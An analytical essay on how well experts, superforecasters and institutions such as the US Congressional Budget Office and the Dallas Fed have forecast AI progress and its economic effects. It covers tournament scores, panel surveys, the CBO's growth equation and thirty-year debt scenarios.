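Well-calibrated forecasters will, on average, assign a probability of about one half to results at least as good as the one that occurs. The experts assigned a quarter and the superforecasters a tenth.

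The four misses in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The tests are closely related, and language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything, which raised all four scores together. If the tests were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of giving a probability of a fifth or less, on every test, to scores at least as high as the actual ones.

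The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air were 32 and 60 times too high, respectively. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology.

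### Three less quoted results

Partly for that reason, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Knowledge and practice clearly help, since both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

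Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The rules' success is therefore weak evidence that extending the trend would have got the AI questions right. It does suggest that an institution should always publish the extrapolation beside an expert forecast.

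The institute hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views deserve more trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run views were all close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants didn't differ consistently in their views on the risks by 2100.

This result partly reflects small samples. If luck affects scores on 38 questions as much as skill does, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, and 169 people are too few to distinguish that from zero. So there could be a modest link that nobody can use yet.

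### Whom to trust about the far future

Neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' smaller errors on AI is a good reason for an official planning for AI risks to choose one group over the other. The superforecasters earned their record mainly on short-run geopolitical questions, and they had no advantage on such questions in this tournament. The experts' lead on AI comes from four related questions about how quickly AI would improve, which is not what the two groups mainly disagree about.

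In a small pilot study, METR and the institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent, so such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the two groups.

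METR's study asked experts and superforecasters how likely four extreme events were, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when METR told them to assume a tenfold acceleration in AI progress. The experts mostly thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. The numbers are uncertain because the study had so few participants, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to the sample.

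Benchmark results can therefore show who was right about the speed of AI progress, but not who is right about its consequences. The official should treat the range of long-run estimates as an open disagreement and ask each side what it expects to see in the next few years if its estimate is right.

Probabilities this small are also hard to measure. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 per cent if it asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million if it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Superforecasters are more used to such numbers and should be less affected, though the institute had not run the same test on them.

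The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and experts put it at 9 per cent.

### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) because the 2022 tournament, held only once, couldn't show how people respond to news. Every month, LEAP surveys AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public.

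AI progress quickly overtook several of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. A score based on so few problems is very imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 62 per cent. Even so, AI reached the score forecast for 2030 years early.

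The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked how long METR's best time horizon at 80 per cent success would be by the end of 2026. It was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

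The panellists' median forecast had the horizon growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which takes one doubling about every seven months. That was METR's trend since 2019. At the more recent pace of four months per doubling, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours. The forecast may have been wrong because it matched the older, slower trend, whether or not the panellists had that trend in mind.

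For later years they expected a sharp slowdown. The median expert thought AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, but even the seven-month trend would reach that level in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, the reverse of 2022.

The same survey gave an 80 per cent chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts' median date for this was 2050, assuming that it happens at all. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen before 2100, the date at which the probability passes one half is closer to the late 2050s.

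Panellists' expectations of AI have risen slowly. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

Recent surveys have asked experts what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth survey, held in June and July 2026, which asked about benefits. The experts expected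 American life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, but expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in both cases.

These pairs of forecasts are more useful to a planner than a single forecast because they show how much depends on the speed of AI progress. They are also harder to check, because at most one of the scenarios will happen. Somebody has to decide which one did, if either, and nobody can score the forecasts for a scenario that didn't happen.

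The institute's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of that year, choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent. The blogger titotal, who had earlier criticised the AI 2027 model, and others objected when the institute reported this as a 23 per cent *chance* of rapid progress.

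The share of votes a panellist predicts for an outcome can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. She should then predict a share of 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10, or 30 per cent. A colleague who considers rapid progress impossible, but expects 30 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would give the same answer. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question.

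The institute accepted the point, and *Introducing LEAP* records the corrected text, which states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that they can score a forecast of votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a reasonable aim, but they could also have asked panellists for their own probabilities.

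Critics also complained that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that there was no option for slower progress. The organisers replied that the slow scenario would still be the "best match" for a slower world, and that some panellists thought it had already arrived. The critics may still be right about robots, but progress in mathematics has already exceeded the slow scenario, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030.

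### A better record over one year

Other forecasters did much better in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted that year's results. Most had followed the field closely, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
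| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24 per cent around the time people were answering. It had also raised the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7 per cent. Still, the median forecasts were close on most of the tests, and some were too high and others too low.

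The group did worse on events outside the tests. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. It expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did. Its median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent every time.

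Epoch AI suggested that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects than for benchmarks. This only partly explains the revenue miss, since forecasters had revenue figures but didn't expect revenue to grow nearly fivefold in a year. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over one year didn't indicate whose longer-term view was right.

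These forecasters had a much easier task than the tournament's participants, who made predictions up to three years ahead before ChatGPT was released. They were also unusually enthusiastic about AI, which improves forecast accuracy in a year of fast progress but would reduce it in a slow year.

### Researchers and company leaders

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over the eighteen months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he concluded that what they said would happen in six months typically took six to eighteen.

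The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The LEAP panel had given a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6 per cent a year, which made an early solution possible but unlikely. Todd, who is on the panel, had given a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

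He also acknowledged other errors. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He attributes much of his error to two mistakes. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as tiny, though on the relevant scale it is about as large as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. He did better after correcting both mistakes, and his forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looks good.

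The comparison favors company leaders more than it should. Their remarks rarely include a probability, and Todd had already seen the results when he decided to read their "six months" as six to eighteen. Leaders also know about unreleased models and decide when to release them, so some of their forecasts are closer to announcements. The most optimistic group will also look the wisest in any period of rapid progress. Todd noted that most forecasters, including himself, were right to expect little effect on total output and employment so far.

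Experts in earlier surveys did not always underestimate AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged their expectations for the following six years to be about right overall. In a mid-2022 repeat of the survey, researchers expected several milestones to take years, but language models reached them within months. An Open Philanthropy review of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks, even though they were competing for money.

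### Why good judgement fails here

Collective forecasts are good in most fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the analysis found systematic bias in some of the areas with the highest stakes.

AI progress is hard to forecast for people who learned forecasting in other fields. A good forecaster starts from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjusts it cautiously. This works very well in geopolitics because most governments survive the year and most threatened wars don't start. Superforecasters win tournaments partly by resisting exciting stories. On a benchmark where scores have been doubling, the same caution leads them to predict a slowdown that there is no reason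 in the data to expect. Todd's habit of splitting the difference between two trends was a mild form of this caution.

How far ahead forecasters have to look also matters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The Olympiad result came about a thousand days after the tournament began, well beyond that 300-day horizon.

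Experience could correct these habits if enough questions resolved, but it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. Suppose every event in a long series has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster always answers 0.7 while another always answers 0.6. The second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected gap matches the usual margin of error only after roughly 320 independent questions. Distinguishing the first forecaster from someone who always answers 0.5 takes about 80. The tournament had 38 resolved questions after three years, and many of them weren't independent.

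Averaging is the usual remedy for individual mistakes, and it did help in the tournament. But it removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If *n* forecasters have errors of typical size σ, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as more people join, and the first stays where it is. For a group of 169:

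| Correlation between errors | Error of the average, compared with one person's | Independent forecasters who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 169 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 9 or 10 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2 |

Participants who read the same papers, use the same AI systems and all distrust forecasts of rapid growth will make strongly correlated errors. Adding another hundred of them would make the median look more authoritative but would not make it much more accurate.

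AI forecasters may not be the outsiders that such a group needs, although they have become very good. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on a wide range of events, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems and found that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse, trailing by about 12 points. But most of these systems run on language models from a handful of companies and use the same news as people do, so they may well miss the same things. They are also less proven on conditional questions, such as what would follow from rapid AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year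 ago and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

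## The US Congressional Budget Office's thirty-year projection

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that estimates what laws will cost the US government, has to forecast the economy every year, so it can't skip AI as too speculative, as a member of a forecasting panel could. Leaving AI out would amount to assuming that it will have no effect on the economy. In February 2026 the CBO assumed that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. How much that assumption changes the forecast depends on the rest of the CBO's method, which is much older than today's AI.

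### From labour and capital to output

CBO starts with potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce. Betz (2025) explained in *CBO's Economic Forecast* that the office projects it with a Solow-type growth model. The model's three main inputs are the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock (machines, buildings and software) and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

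In a paper on its methods, CBO (2026) gave the equation for the version it uses to analyse policy, which it keeps consistent with its main forecast:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *H*^0.6

Here *Y* is potential output, *A* is TFP, *K* is capital services and *H* is the number of hours people would work in normal conditions. The exponent 0.4 is the average share of national income that has gone to owners of capital in the past, which leaves 0.6 for labour. In terms of growth rates, the equation is approximately

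growth of *Y* = growth of *A* + 0.4 × growth of *K* + 0.6 × growth of *H*

If TFP grows by 0.9 per cent, capital by 2 per cent and hours by 0.3 per cent, output grows by 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.18, or about 1.9 per cent.

Forecasters can estimate hours worked from population figures and capital from investment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is harder to forecast because nobody observes it directly. It is the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, and a CBO paper quoted by the Cato Institute calls it "a measure of unexplained growth in output". According to Betz, the office projected TFP in 2025 from a weighted average of the previous 25 years, then adjusted the result for policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of that period. For example, tax incentives for research raise the projection, and a loss of immigrant scientists and engineers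 lowers it. Betz added that the office was working on better ways to combine these adjustments with the trend.

A separate model forecasts actual output, which can differ from potential output for a few years in a boom or a recession. Over thirty years these swings matter much less than the growth of potential output.

Faster productivity growth also leads to more investment. If capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, *g*, and TFP and hours grow at rates *a* and *h*, then *g* = *a* + 0.4*g* + 0.6*h*, which gives

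*g* = *a*/0.6 + *h*

An extra percentage point of TFP growth across the whole economy would therefore add one point to output growth at first and about 1.7 points eventually. CBO's usual TFP figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the economy, so an extra point of TFP growth in that sector would add 0.75 points to output growth at first, rising towards 1.25. Over a few decades, the average effect would be roughly one point.

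### Current law and the middle of the range

CBO's baseline assumes that current laws generally stay in place and that changes already written into them take effect. Betz's example is the deduction for state and local taxes, which is capped at $40,000 in 2025 and at $10,000 after 2029. The baseline includes this drop even if everyone in Washington expects Congress to cancel it. The baseline is a benchmark for measuring the effect of new laws and only partly a prediction.

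In its January forecast, the office said it aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law" (CBO, 2026). CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that real growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, the two-thirds range for average growth including inflation is 2.7 to 5.1 per cent a year. If inflation is 2 per cent, the top of that range is real growth of about 3 per cent.

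Ranges like these reflect how much the economy has varied in the past. They are a good guide to recessions and oil shocks, which have happened before, but of little use for estimating the chance of a change that isn't in the data.

CBO's ordinary forecasting errors are already large. In 2007 it projected that the American economy would produce about 13 per cent more in 2017 than it actually did, according to Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate, an error of about 1.2 points a year for a decade. The Cato Institute criticizes CBO for underestimating growth during the booms of the 1980s and late 1990s, and calls its extrapolation of past productivity "lazy". That is too harsh, because neither superforecasters nor experts individually beat simple trend extrapolation in the 2022 tournament. But since CBO has missed by more than a point a year for ordinary reasons, it could not tell from total output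 alone whether its 0.1-point estimate for AI was right.

### A tenth of a point

CBO published its first report on AI in December 2024, at the request of the House Budget Committee (2024). The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024), is qualitative and contains no forecast. It describes the size, timing and even the direction of AI's effects on the budget as uncertain.

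Fourteen months later, CBO (2026) included AI in its February 2026 outlook. It expected productivity to grow faster as more people and firms adopted generative AI, but an ageing population to hold back the labour supply. It projected output growth of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036. It expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year, making output about 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be. Lawder and Cowan called this a "nominal" boost in their report for Reuters, and noted that it undercut the Trump administration's argument that productivity gains from AI justify lower interest rates.

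Federal debt held by the public is 101 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026. CBO projects that it will reach 120 per cent in 2036, above the record of 106 per cent set in 1946, and 175 per cent in 2056. The American Action Forum reports that CBO expects spending to rise from 23.3 to 27.9 per cent of GDP over those thirty years, and revenue from 17.5 to 18.8 per cent.

The figure for 2056 depends on productivity growth over the whole period, but CBO has not said what it assumes about AI after the first decade. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) points out this omission, which is odd because AI would have had the most time to spread in the last twenty years of the projection.

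### Thirty years of compounding

The table shows the effect of a boost that raises annual economic growth above an assumed baseline of 1.8 per cent for thirty years.

| Extra growth (points a year) | Size after 30 years (start = 1) | Larger than without the boost by | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | – | 39 years |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 3% | 37 years |
| 1 | 2.29 | 34% | 25 years |
| 3 | 4.08 | 139% | 15 years |

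Adding 0.1 percentage points to annual growth would enlarge the economy after thirty years by less than two years of normal growth, while adding 3 points would make it more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. No plausible error in the forecasts of population or investment would change the projection as much as that 3-point increase.

CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* projects that federal debt in 2053 would be 137 per cent of GDP if productivity grew half a percentage point faster than in the baseline, and 228 per cent if it grew half a point slower. A later version, summarised by the American Action Forum, found that half a point less growth would leave output in 2054 about 14 per cent lower and income per person $17,400 lower. Half a point more growth would raise income per person by $20,800, a larger change because growth compounds.

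Raising productivity growth from half a percentage point below the CBO's baseline to half a point above it changes projected debt by 91 per cent of GDP. The CBO's whole allowance for AI is a tenth of a point of productivity growth.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats AI as raising the productivity of workers and machines together, and does not include AI that replaces workers. If hours worked stay fixed, ten times as much capital raises output only about 2.5-fold (10^0.4), because there are fewer workers per machine. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, ten times as many machines could produce ten times as much.

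The exponents also fix workers' share of income at 60 per cent, however capable the machines become. This is a serious limitation in a budget model because the government taxes wages and profits differently. If working hours fall by 6 per cent, the equation lowers output by about 3.6 per cent. But a company that replaces its staff with software usually expects to produce at least as much without them.

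Growth in the equation cannot speed up by itself either, because CBO's *A* lacks the feedback loop in the models of automated AI research. The office would have to enter a higher number for later years. The 25-year average would also respond slowly if growth did change. If TFP growth rose from 1 to 2 per cent for five years, and all 25 years counted equally, the average would rise only to 1.2 per cent. CBO weights the years, so its own average might rise faster or slower, and its staff can adjust the result.

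Using a single central number causes a different problem, which a better equation would not fix. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth for thirty years and a 10 per cent chance that it adds 3. The median outcome is an economy 3 per cent larger than without AI. The average outcome is 17 per cent larger, about what a steady boost of half a point would produce, although neither scenario includes such a boost. If the forecast uses the median, the fast scenario does not affect it, and the forecast would be the same if AI added 30 points in that scenario instead of 3.

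### What the job requires

CBO has a good reason to publish one baseline. Congress uses it to compare the costs of different bills, and with two baselines, the sponsors of a tax cut could choose the one with faster growth. The office also has a mandate to be objective and impartial. Since the administration was already relying on AI productivity in its case for lower interest rates, either a large allowance for AI or none at all would have looked like taking sides.

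CBO must base its projections on current law, so it cannot assume that Congress will tax AI companies, support displaced workers or restrict AI development, although very fast AI progress would probably lead to at least one of these. The rule does not restrict what CBO may assume about technology.

The office chose much of the rest itself. The law doesn't fix labour's share at 0.6 or require a 25-year average. The National Taxpayers Union notes that the law doesn't strictly require the long-term outlook, unlike the ten-year baseline. CBO already publishes scenarios with faster and slower productivity growth beside its baseline, and it could add one in which AI replaces workers and the capital share rises. That would need a different production function and some awkward assumptions, but no change in the office's mandate.

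The small number for AI is a judgement about AI, not a result of the equation, which would work just as well with 1 or 3 as with 0.1.

### The argument from slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for expecting AI's effects to be slow. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve in months, but a hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

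Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the Internet as "normal" technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

Dynan and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones's related finding that American output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though major new technologies arrived in that time. One explanation is that each new technology made up for the fading contribution of older ones. If AI does the same, a forecaster who adds its full benefit to the past trend counts some growth twice, because the trend of the past 25 years already includes the benefits of the Internet and smartphones.

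Current data fit this view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, found that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and the paper attributes the recent pickup in productivity growth to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

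This argument strongly supports a small estimate for the next few years and reasonably supports one for the period to 2036, but it is much weaker support for a small estimate for 2056. If AI follows the path of electricity, most of the gain should arrive after the first decade, in the years for which CBO has published no assumption. Low productivity effects in 2026 are also consistent with both views, since someone who expects very rapid growth in the 2030s would expect roughly the same data today.

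The 150-year record is also limited because people did nearly all the research throughout that period, and new machines mostly took over particular tasks while leaving people plenty of others. The record shows that such technologies did not raise the growth rate for long. The two sides disagree about whether AI is such a technology, and the record can't settle that question.

### A former director's view

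Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square in July 2026 that if he were writing a forecast now, he "would put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence". He didn't say how much bigger, and added, "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. He concluded that policymakers should prepare for several possibilities, and said that Congress was "definitely behind" on the subject.

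He and the economists Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner had just published four scenarios for the next thirty years. The scenarios build on CBO's latest projection and its earlier tests of sensitivity to productivity growth, and each adds an effect of AI beyond the 0.1 points that CBO already includes.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Reduction in workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
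|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's baseline | – | – | – | – | 175 |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | 136 |
| Greater inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 16% higher | 126 |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 16% higher | 126 |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 35% higher | 126 |

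Debt rises from its present level in all four scenarios, but much less than in CBO's baseline. With shared gains, it is 39 points lower than in the baseline. About 30 of those points have little to do with AI and arise because government spending other than interest grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security benefits for new retirees rise with wages, but people who have already retired get increases only in line with prices. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes 2 points. The remaining 7 come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger economy even though interest rates rise.

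Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen. Pensioners would fall further behind workers, and public services would shrink relative to everything else people buy. Over the past sixty years, neither revenue nor non-defence spending on annually funded programmes has shown a trend relative to GDP. If Congress used the gains to keep these ratios stable, much of the improvement in the debt would disappear. Elmendorf told The Center Square that faster growth would help the budget only if the government did nothing about the disruption, which he neither expects nor recommends.

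When gains go to the top fifth instead of everyone, debt falls by another 10 points because high earners pay more of their income in tax. Their average tax rate is 25.9 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for all households.

In the last row, twice as much extra growth leaves debt exactly where it was, because the extra income goes entirely to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the tax rate at roughly 10 per cent for new investments that only just cover their costs. Income from existing assets and from unusually high profits is subject to corporate tax of 21 per cent and then an effective capital gains tax of about 9 per cent, which together take 28 per cent (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). They assume half the income is of each kind, which gives an average rate of 19 per cent, and reduce that to 15 per cent to allow for tax evasion. If the same income were shared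 between the capital and the labour of the top fifth, debt would be 94 points below the baseline, at 81 per cent of GDP, lower than it is today.

The difference between 126 and 81 per cent comes entirely from who earns the money and how it is taxed. A model with a fixed labour share can't produce this kind of result, so Dynan and colleagues had to impose the shift to capital from outside. They also assumed that additional investment would make up for the work of the people who lost their jobs. Their scenarios show what replacing labour would do to the budget, but they don't explain how it would happen or how fast.

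They attached no probabilities to the scenarios, which they consider "exceedingly difficult" to do, so nobody can score the scenarios. That may not matter much for planning, because some policies would help in several scenarios. Elmendorf would start with training and job placement for everyone who loses a job, since officials can rarely establish whether AI was the cause.

The scenarios are also fairly cautious. The fastest adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is less than CBO's error for the decade after 2007. None comes close to the explosive growth that some economists now model.

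## The Dallas Fed's singularity chart and economists' growth forecasts

Elmendorf and his co-authors stopped at one extra percentage point of productivity growth. A year earlier, in June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks, had charted possible outcomes far beyond that. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots American GDP per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 along four lines.

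| Line | Path after 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 1.9% growth a year | Data since 1870 |
| AI boost | 2.1% a year for ten years | Low end of a range from Goldman Sachs |
| Benign singularity | Shoots upwards | None; labelled hypothetical |
| Extinction | Falls to zero | None; labelled hypothetical |

The trend has held through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, so AI may just be the latest technology to sustain it. Wynne and Derr thought it more reasonable to expect AI to raise annual growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade. That would make growth 2.2 per cent, but the chart shows 2.1 per cent, the figure Thornhill reported in *Who's right about AI*. With either figure, income per person in 2050 would be only 2 or 3 per cent above the trend.

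Wynne and Derr gave no equation or probability for the two singularity lines, and they saw little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either. The extinction line ends in a mathematical singularity, since GDP per person is zero divided by zero when there is no output and no people.

### Should a central bank draw extinction?

The political scientist Sean Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two lines rest on no model, no regression and not even a spreadsheet, and called them "stories with axes". He worried that people, who trust the Federal Reserve because it measures things, may mistake a drawn curve for an estimate. His worry was reasonable, since Thornhill wrote of a central bank that had decided to "model the economic impact of human extinction", which nobody at the Dallas Fed had done. In May 2026 the chart was still circulating widely,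 and Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* presented it as new.

The argument for including the singularity lines is that leaving an outcome out of a chart amounts to treating it as impossible. With only the two estimated lines, the chart would have suggested that all the uncertainty about AI comes to 2 or 3 per cent of income in 2050. Wynne and Derr didn't believe that, and pointed out that scientists in the field take extinction seriously enough to call for guidelines. The budget office's baseline also leaves out these outcomes.

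This defence justifies naming the outcomes but does little to justify drawing them, because a curve must have a starting date and a slope. By Richey's reading, both singularity lines leave the trend soon after 2027, and the article gives no reason for that year. A sentence under the chart could have named both possibilities without dating them.

A bigger problem is that the chart shows nothing between the lines. Goldman Sachs's economists estimated that AI could add 0.3 to 3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 1.5. Wynne and Derr reported the whole range in their text but drew only its lowest value, though they included two lines that have no source. Ten years at the median estimate would leave income about 16 per cent above the trend, and ten years at the highest would leave it about 34 per cent above.

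Other economists' estimates of how much AI will raise productivity growth differ widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year in the near term. They also cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year once AI can do nearly everything people can.

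### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like on its way to a singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, revised from a 2015 draft), he defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year.

His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 1.25 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. When the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and this fast-improving input gradually comes to dominate production. When it is below 1, firms still use more computing but spend a shrinking share of their money on it, and slow-growing labour limits economic growth.

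Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25, and capital whose productivity improves by 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, growth becomes very rapid. Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the pace of innovation never changes in this simulation. Growth accelerates because machines produce more machines and workers matter less and less. Wages also soar because the few tasks left to people become extremely valuable.

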